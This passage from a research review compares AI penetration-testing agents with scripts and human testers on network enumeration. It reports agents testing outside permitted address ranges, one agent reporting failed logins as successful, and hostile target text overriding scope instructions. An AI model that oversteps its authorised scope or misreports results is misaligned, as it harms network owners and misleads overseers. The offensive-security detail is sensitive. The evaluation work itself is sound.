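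The researchers first tried existing systems on ten of the networks. These included PentestGPT, an open-source agent called CAI, and ExpertPromptShell, in which a model writes shell commands under a prompt they prepared with a security expert. They also ran Caldera, a rule-based attack simulator from the non-profit MITRE that uses no language model. Caldera chooses from a library of more than 1,000 actions using several fixed strategies.

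All of these systems largely failed. ExpertPromptShell with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, stealing some of the data from two networks. Caldera frequently attacked the machine it was running on. Its failure shows that a large library of scripted actions isn't enough without a good way to choose among them. But it is weak evidence about scripted enumeration, because Caldera simulates whole attacks and the researchers didn't score the machines or services it found.

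### What the agents did wrong

Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each network and compared the logs with it. They looked most closely at ExpertPromptShell on the two networks where it had done best. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, such as attempts to guess SSH passwords or exploit services that were not vulnerable. It carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. The researchers report that the systems consistently got both exploits and network scans wrong.

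The first range probably overstates the waste if the goal is a complete inventory. The researchers labelled a command irrelevant if neither the program nor the machine running it matched the reference solution, then checked by hand for alternative ways to complete the attack. A command that identified a real service outside the attack path could therefore count as irrelevant.

Some systems found services but then failed to examine them, and an end-to-end score doesn't reflect those discoveries. CAI, running on Sonnet 4, used nine commands to discover the external web servers. It then tried three unrelated exploits and gave up without looking for a weakness in the servers it had found. PentestGPT also found a web server and recommended looking for vulnerabilities, but it didn't suggest a command to do so. It never got past six commands on any network.

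ExpertPromptShell had the opposite problem, because it kept all its output in the prompt. In one run it issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

### Fixed code for each task

Incalmo has the model choose tasks instead of writing commands. The five tasks are scanning a network, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, and copying data out. The model requests tasks through a short Python function, which can include a loop. For example, one function can look up every external network and request a scan of each.

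Ordinary code then carries out the task. For a scan, it runs Nmap and Nikto, a web server scanner. Parsers convert the output into records of machines and services and store them in a database, which the model can query for details. The model never has to supply Nmap's options or copy a port number out of a long listing. A separate service searches the stored records for possible routes to a target.

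Keeping raw output out of the prompt can save a lot of space. Noumi and colleagues calculate that a model with a 200,000-token window begins to lose early results after fewer than seven phases if each phase adds 28,000 tokens. If each phase adds a 1,500-token summary instead, the window has room for about 125 phases. These figures come from a formula, not an experiment, and assume that the summaries keep everything the model will need.

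The researchers ran Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell on all 40 networks with Sonnet 4, giving each system five trials per network of up to 75 minutes each. Incalmo reached at least one target in at least one of the five trials on 37 networks, and ExpertPromptShell did so on three. On 28 networks, Incalmo reached at least one target in every trial. Over the five trials combined, it reached every target in only nine networks and at least half of the targets in 21. ExpertPromptShell never reached more than 24% of the targets in any network.

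Successful Incalmo attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Scripts didn't prevent every inefficiency. In one trial with the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, Incalmo lost 35 minutes by taking over all 15 external web servers twice.

### Why scanning can't take all the credit

Incalmo's lead of 37 to 3 over ExpertPromptShell may come from the steps after scanning. Incalmo also scripts exploitation, movement between machines and data theft, and ExpertPromptShell often failed at those steps. The study reports neither host recall nor port recall, so the two systems could have found similar numbers of services.

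Several variants help to narrow down the cause.

| Setup | Who carries out the tasks | Networks with at least one target reached |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertPromptShell, Sonnet 4 | Model | 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo, Sonnet 4 | Fixed code | 37 of 40 |
| Incalmo, each of ten models | Fixed code | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the five tasks, each of ten models | Model, using 19 smaller scripted actions | 0 of 10 |
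| Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 for planning and all tasks | Model | 0 of 3 |

In the fourth setup, the model could still query the database and didn't have to write its own shell commands, but it never succeeded, so correct individual commands were evidently not enough. The five large tasks also reduce the number of decisions the model has to make, much as batch scanning does.

In the last setup, the researchers replaced the fixed code with model-driven agents that had up to ten interactions per task. Incalmo failed on all three networks when they replaced all five at once, but it could still succeed when they replaced one at a time. They list network scanning among the tasks at which the model-driven agents showed promise. This is the study's closest comparison between a model's scans and a script's, and it gives no sign that the scans had to be scripted. However, three networks are too few to settle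 the question, and the score still measures whether the attack reached a target.

The experiment also needs a version of Incalmo with no model. A simple loop could scan every reachable subnet, try each route that the route-finding service lists, and repeat from every captured machine. Caldera isn't a substitute for this because it uses different actions and strategies. The loop might do well, because ten models of very different sizes all succeeded on most of the networks, which suggests that the choice of planner mattered less than the code. In many trials the model also didn't explore routes that the service could have listed, and in some it stopped after reaching one target.

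The three networks where Incalmo failed are the most useful evidence about enumeration. Each required one scan from outside to find a vulnerable web server and another from inside to find a vulnerable database system. The models didn't seem to recognize that scanning from a different place can give different results. The researchers suggest improving the route-finding service, but a fixed rule to rescan from every newly captured machine might solve the problem more simply.

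Incalmo's exploit library also covers weaknesses that the same researchers built into the test networks, such as a well-known flaw in the web framework Apache Struts. This overlap resembles the matched knowledge base in the CVE tests and could inflate Incalmo's result of 37 out of 40. Incalmo later failed on the live university network that Lin and colleagues used, so that result is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

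### AEGIS

Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, limit the model to an even smaller part of the scanning. They prepare attack scenarios for defence exercises at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre. Before building their system, they tried Cochise, an agent that specializes in attacks on several machines, and OpenHands, a general coding agent, on an exercise network of 46 machines. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours each.

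The researchers report that both agents succeeded at reconnaissance and kept track of what they had found. But both searched too narrowly. Cochise kept returning to minor weaknesses on a web server instead of enumerating other machines. After breaking in, OpenHands scanned only one internal subnet and ignored other common private address ranges. Success at reconnaissance therefore doesn't imply high recall here. The researchers had full access to every machine and could have calculated recall, but they don't report it.

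AEGIS uses that full access to run scripts that log in to each Linux and Windows machine and list its installed software, running services and listening ports. A model, Kimi K2, then selects extra scans for particular applications, such as a WordPress scanner for a WordPress site, and scripts run them with preset options. Other models interpret any output that has no fixed format, so the accuracy of some results still depends on models.

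Scripts also scan from each machine to every other to find which ports each can reach. A network of 46 machines has up to 2,070 source-target pairs. Scanning them all covers the differences in reachability between locations, which Incalmo failed to handle. An agent would take far longer if it decided on each scan separately.

Logging in avoids several problems with scanning from outside. The operating system can list a UDP service that doesn't answer probes. A package list also gives the exact release of each program, which helps identify back-ported fixes that a banner doesn't show. But an outside tester normally can't log in, so AEGIS is better evidence about how an administrator should compile an inventory than about how an outside agent should explore a network.

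Before the exercise, AEGIS found unintended open ports, default passwords and overly permissive firewall rules. The scripts may have found the ports without the model. The researchers didn't test a version of AEGIS that chose scans from a fixed table instead of using the model. A table would probably be enough for predictable choices, such as running a WordPress scanner on a WordPress site. They report that the whole system cut scenario preparation from months to days, but most of that work is finding and testing exploits.

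### Ordinary coding agents as a baseline

Researchers also need to compare a specialized harness with a simpler agent that uses the same model. Dhakal and colleagues did this for web attacks in July 2026. They ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with no security features added, on 104 challenges and compared its scores with the published results of two specialized systems, MAPTA and the new version of PentestGPT.

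| Model | Codex, average of two passes | Specialized system | Gap | Codex, solved in either pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | MAPTA, 76.9% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | PentestGPT, 85.0% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

The specialized systems solved more challenges than Codex did in a single attempt, but two Codex attempts combined solved slightly more than either system. With GPT-5, the two Codex attempts solved 81 challenges for about $55, while MAPTA solved 80 for $21. These gaps are approximate because the researchers didn't rerun the specialized systems and had to repair about 40 of the challenges.

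Changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness did. Codex averaged 92.3% with GPT-5.5, 25 points higher than with GPT-5, although the GPT-5.5 runs also had a higher spending limit. Adding detailed security instructions to the prompt lowered the GPT-5 scores and raised the cost by about $5 a pass.

Each agent received the address of one web application and didn't have to find machines or open ports, so these results don't measure network enumeration. The study does show how much a harness's apparent advantage can depend on the baseline. ExpertPromptShell's three successes out of 40 came from a 2025 model, and newer models have since completed AISI's range of about 20 machines. The gap between Incalmo and a plain agent could be much smaller today.

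With GPT-5, a failed attempt cost an average of $0.51 and a successful one $0.15. With GPT-5.5, the figures were $3.47 and $0.44. Failed attempts cost more because the agent keeps looking until it gives up or reaches a limit. An agent enumerating services that may not exist could do the same, whereas a script stops at the end of its list.

### Dividing the work

There is a strong case for scripting the first sweep and the port scans, even without a direct comparison. These jobs involve trying every item on a known list, and a model adds delay and may skip some items. *SoK* (2025), a review that scores published security agents on their capabilities, links success at reconnaissance to a wide range of tools and a record of what the agent has already seen. Elaborate reasoning added little where the main difficulty was covering everything. PentestEval also uses fixed tools for the collection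 stage.

Ordinary code should also store the results, compare version numbers, repeat scans from each new location and enforce the permitted address range. Noumi and colleagues argue that an instruction in the prompt can't reliably enforce the range, because it doesn't block a command that breaks the rule. Text from a hostile target may also cause the model to disregard the instruction. A filter between the model and the scanner can reject any address outside the range.

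Models are better suited to the work that follows a service's reply. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, explain that scanners such as Nmap, OpenVAS and Nessus typically run through a checklist of tests, sometimes thousands, but don't use what one test finds in another. If a scan of shared folders finds a text file with a possible login, the scanner doesn't try that login elsewhere. A model can recognize the login in an ordinary note and identify why it matters.

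Even this job can be split between an agent and a script. AEGIS tries each discovered login against every reachable remote-login and file-sharing service by a fixed procedure, because Tung and colleagues consider such exhaustive work unsuitable for an agent's trial and error. The model is most useful for noticing the login. Unfamiliar software can probably be handled the same way, with a model recognizing an application and a script then checking every other machine for it.

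The evidence for these uses of models is weaker than the evidence for scripted scanning. No study has measured how many services or correct identifications a model adds to a good script's results, or what each addition costs. Incalmo's figures of 12 to 54 minutes and at most $15 are for whole attacks, not for scanning alone. A scripted scan has no model fee, but someone has to write and maintain the script, and none of these studies reports what that costs.

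## Agents compared with human testers

Scripts leave most of the interpretation to people, so evaluators also need to compare agents with human testers. The fullest comparison so far is a December 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University. They gave ten security professionals and several agents the same job on a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

### The ARTEMIS study

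The network had 12 subnets, seven open to the Internet and five reachable only through a private connection. Most machines ran Unix-like systems, with a few Windows machines and smart devices. The human and AI testers worked from the same kind of Kali Linux machine and had a login with a student's permissions. They had to find, exploit and document weaknesses. The human professionals had up to ten hours of active work within four days and were paid $2,000 each.

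The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model keeps a to-do list and starts sub-agents for individual tasks. A separate component tries to reproduce each reported weakness and sends failures back to the supervisor. If the supervisor ends its work early, the harness summarizes the progress, clears the context window and starts a new session. This allowed ARTEMIS to run for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

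One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other, called the mixed version here, rotated the supervisor role among five models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

### How the scoring worked

Lin and colleagues gave each valid weakness a score based on its difficulty and severity:

exploited: score = D + E + W

confirmed but not exploited: score = D − 0.2E + W

D is the difficulty of detecting the weakness and E is the difficulty of exploiting it, each rated from 1 to 10. W is the severity weight, from 1 for informational findings to 8 for critical ones.

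For example, several testers logged in to a Dell server-management console with its default password. D and E were both 3 and the severity was critical, so the finding earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. One professional reported an unpatched system without exploiting it, which earned 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4 points. Testers earned no points for correctly identifying a service that had no weakness.

### Results

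The table shows the top three testers, the remaining agents that reported anything, and the lowest-scoring professional. Duplicate reports count as invalid.

| Rank of 15 | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed version | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
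| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but the top scores are close enough that one more finding could have changed the order. The fourth-place professional has 85.8 points in the ranking, although the severities in the paper's list of findings add up to eight points more. That would raise the score to 93.8, just behind ARTEMIS.

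The harness made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research agent. On Cybench, a set of short capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 did almost equally well in ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%). ARTEMIS's large advantage appeared only on the large network, where an agent has to keep working for hours and remember what it has found.

The other agents stopped much sooner. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, Jones (2025) reports that Codex ran for 17 minutes and both CyAgent setups for less than two hours. Jones, who co-authored the study and works for the AI security company Gray Swan, says only ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled in early reconnaissance because its task plan was rigid,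 so none of the three reported any findings.

### How people and agents enumerated

All the professionals began by scanning the subnets with Nmap or a faster alternative, RustScan or Masscan. They then ran Nuclei to look for known weaknesses, Gobuster to guess the names of hidden web pages, and scripts of their own. Some waited for the scans to finish, while others explored by hand as the scans ran. The best two testers balanced automated scans with thorough manual checks, and the weaker testers relied too much on unchecked output.

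In the paper, one strong professional started scans of the public and private subnets within five minutes of each other, and about 20 minutes later was testing a mail server the scans had found. The two opening commands used version detection but named no ports, so they covered only Nmap's default ports. Professionals can therefore start with the same gaps in port coverage as agents, although this one also ran further scans in the background.

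ARTEMIS started with a lighter sweep, pinging every address and then trying 15 common TCP ports on those that hadn't answered. It then ran fuller scans of machines that looked interesting. The first sweep would have missed a machine that didn't answer pings and ran only a database on an unusual port.

The clearest difference came after the scans. The same professional noticed an LDAP server, which holds a directory of an organization's users and machines, and noted that it was worth investigating later, but never did. When an ARTEMIS sub-agent reported an LDAP server, the supervisor immediately assigned another sub-agent to investigate. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.8 on average, so it could follow a new lead without dropping the current one.

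Parallel work didn't guarantee that ARTEMIS would follow every lead. Only the mixed version and three of the professionals reported open access to an LDAP directory. The GPT-5 version could also start sub-agents, but it didn't report the open access in its ten scored hours.

The mixed version of ARTEMIS also reported network devices that accepted SNMP's default password. Only one professional did the same. This is a sign of progress, because GPT-4o failed to find SNMP without help in AutoPenBench. However, one report doesn't show how many SNMP services ARTEMIS missed.

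The published list of findings roughly shows how much of the work was enumeration. A detection difficulty of 1 means the weakness was part of a documented function, and 2 means a vulnerability scanner could detect it. These two levels account for 42 of the professionals' 69 valid reports, 8 of ARTEMIS's 15, and 10 of the 12 from Codex and CyAgent. Most testers therefore earned many of their points by noticing exposed services. Codex and CyAgent did little else. Lin and colleagues say these agents lost sight of the larger task after the initial scans.

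### Pages that browsers and agents couldn't use

Six of the ten professionals found a Dell management server that accepted a default password. An older Dell management server had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a command-line web client that could ignore the certificate problem.

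Human professionals did better than the ARTEMIS agent with TinyPilot, a device that lets someone control a computer through a web page. Eight professionals used an unprotected TinyPilot console to take over a Windows machine. ARTEMIS found the device and identified the product, but had trouble with the graphical page. It searched for known weaknesses in that version of TinyPilot, reported some minor faults in the web settings, and moved on. A list of the services each had found would not have shown this difference, because ARTEMIS found the service and missed only what it allowed a visitor to do.

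ARTEMIS also reported failed logins as successful. A web server sends the code "200 OK" when it delivers a page, and ARTEMIS treated this code as proof that a default password had worked. The server had redirected it to the login page, which anyone using a browser would have seen.

The assessors rejected five reports from the GPT-5 version, but most of them probably didn't contain false information about the network. One was a duplicate. Three concerned pages of a web application that outsiders could apparently reach, which the assessors didn't accept as a weakness. The fifth claimed a default login on a remote-control device, possibly because of the "200 OK" mistake. The 55% validity rate therefore understates how accurately this version described the network. The rejections also show that a separate component for reproducing findings doesn't remove every bad report.

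### The hint experiment

The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four weaknesses that the human testers had found but it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version five levels of help, from detailed hints down to only the name of the machine, with one attempt of up to two hours at each level.

| Weakness | High hints | Medium hints | Low hints | General information | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
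| Open mail relay | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Database flaw in a login page | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Script injection in a profile editor | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Unprotected TinyPilot console | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

ARTEMIS found each weakness at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main problem was recognizing weaknesses, since it could usually carry out the technical steps. The last column supports this, because ARTEMIS already knew which machine to examine and still missed three of the four weaknesses. It often reported a lesser problem on the machine and moved on.

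With one attempt per hint level, chance probably had a large effect. ARTEMIS found the TinyPilot console with almost no help but missed it with the most. According to the paper's text, ARTEMIS succeeded with high and medium hints, but this contradicts the results table. The experiment also provides little evidence about finding machines, since even the lowest hint level named the right one.

### Cost

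The GPT-5 version cost $291 for 16 hours, or about $18 an hour, and the mixed version cost $944, or $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues compare these rates with the average US penetration tester's salary of $125,034 a year, about $60 an hour.

The paper's summary mentions both ARTEMIS's second place and its $18 hourly rate, but these belong to different versions. The version that placed second cost about as much per hour as a salaried tester, and the $18 version placed seventh. The table below gives a fairer comparison, assuming that ARTEMIS's hourly cost was constant and that every professional worked the full ten hours.

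| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Valid reports | Cost per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at the US salary | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the study's fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

Both versions are cheaper in the table, but the table counts a minor fault the same as a critical one. The agents' figures also exclude the cost of supervision. A researcher watched each agent throughout its run, ready to stop it, and someone sorted the valid reports from the rest.

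*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* gives an earlier estimate of an agent's costs. In six two-hour runs on the GOAD practice network in January 2025, an agent using OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o took over accounts at an average cost of $17.47 each. Happe and Cito compare this with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing firms typically charge, but they didn't have people attack the same network. The average also counts repeat takeovers of the same account. The six runs cost about $139 in total and yielded five different accounts, or about $28 each. About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid, compared with 17% of its 46 commands for the scanner Nmap, so it used Nmap better than most of its other tools.

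Those models are now old. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that newer ones have raised the same agent's success rate by a factor of 16 to 25. It also describes this agent and Incalmo as equal to junior testers, which is hard to reconcile with Incalmo's complete failure on the university network.

### What the university study didn't measure

The study's main limitation as evidence about enumeration is that Lin and colleagues counted weaknesses rather than the share of machines or services each tester found. The best professional may have found fewer services than ARTEMIS but made better use of them, or the reverse.

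Nothing in the professionals' results suggests that any of them covered the whole network. Together they found 49 different weaknesses. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. The differences could come from what each person scanned or what each chose to examine afterwards.

The study's records might partly answer this. The researchers saved every professional's terminal output and network connections. If they have similar logs for the agents, they could pool the services that any person or agent found, verify them, and calculate what share each tester had found by the end of each hour. The pool would omit services that everyone missed, so each share would overstate true recall.

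The comparison is also small, with ten people and one run of each agent setup. Ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so noisy scanning carried less risk than it would in a real attack.

ARTEMIS may have had a further advantage. Lin and colleagues write that they designed a second version of its harness after comparing an earlier one with the strong professional described above. If they used the second version in the ranking, its design drew on that professional's work on the same network.

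### People with and without a model

*Beyond Automation*, the larger experiment on testers with and without a model, came closer to measuring coverage. Forty testers, in 20 pairs matched mainly by experience, each spent eight hours on their own copy of a network with one public zone and three internal ones. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same agent also ran once without a person.

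| | People alone | People with the model | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 5.6 (average) | 15.3 (average) | 22 |
| Machines with at least one finding | 2.55 (average) | 5.70 (average) | Not given |
| Findings on internal machines | 3 of 20 people | 13 of 20 people | None |
| Actions outside the permitted range | 0 (median) | 5.5 (median) | 73 |

Access to the model more than doubled the number of machines on which people found something, though this still isn't host recall.

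Working alone, the agent had more findings than the average person in either group, but it never got past the public zone. It kept working on one website instead of switching to a more promising application. One tester's model stalled on the same website until the tester sent it to the other application, and from there it reached the internal network. Another tester asked the model to reconsider its earlier observations, which led it to a service it had overlooked. People stepped in 1,131 times, about a fifth of them during information gathering.

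Runs of the same model also tended to follow the same route. Of the 13 people who reached internal machines with the model's help, 12 entered through the same application. Two people without the model got in through a network gateway, a route that never worked for anyone using the model. The group with the model made 104 distinct findings, and the other group made 62, including 16 that the first group missed. Pooling several runs of one agent may therefore uncover less than pooling the work of different people.

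The model also created more work for reviewers. They received three times as many findings from people who used it, and rejected 25.5% of them, compared with about 19% from people who didn't. Fifteen of the 20 people with the model tested something outside the permitted range, compared with two of those without it. One tester asked the model to check two permitted subnets, and it found a third and began testing that too. The researchers counted a scan of a whole forbidden subnet as one action, so the totals don't show how many machines were affected.

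Model fees added only about 5%, or roughly $7.50 a person, to what the researchers paid the testers. The researchers tested one model on one network and ran the agent alone just once, so its failure to get inside could have been bad luck.

### Timed comparisons

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people on capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier RAND study. Novices and more technical users had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers didn't time enumeration separately, and most of the people weren't professional testers. One model also benefited from changes that another had left on the target, which would have shortened its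 time.

The only timed comparison of an agent and a person in enumeration itself comes from one investigation in Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint study with the cloud security company Wiz. The investigators wanted to know how an intruder had entered a company's server, which showed visitors only a blank error page. They gave an agent three directories that an earlier search had found by trying about 60,000 names. (Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* reports about five directories.) The agent attacked those directories for an hour, making about 500 tool calls, without success. A person then tried 350,000 names and found an exposed administration page in about five minutes.

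The person had watched the agent fail, so the five minutes don't include the time it took to learn that the known directories led nowhere. Most of the person's success also came from using a longer list of names, which a script could have run just as quickly. The person's contribution was to doubt that the first search was complete. The agent treated the partial list as complete, much as other agents have stopped looking for ports after a default scan. An evaluator could test for this by giving an agent a scan result with known gaps and checking whether it searches again.

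The same study included ten web challenges, which an experienced tester had solved in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved nine. One of the nine depended on finding an open folder called "uploads", which an experienced person with standard tools would find quickly. The agents instead wrote their own scripts and word lists, and failed whenever the list lacked "uploads". They were better at recognizing software. One identified the Spring Boot framework from the layout of an error message and solved that challenge in six steps.

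When the agents had to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges, they solved fewer of them, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested each one superficially, whereas the human tester narrowed the search as promising signs appeared. These tests date from mid to late 2025, and Irregular notes that models released since then can do more without human help.
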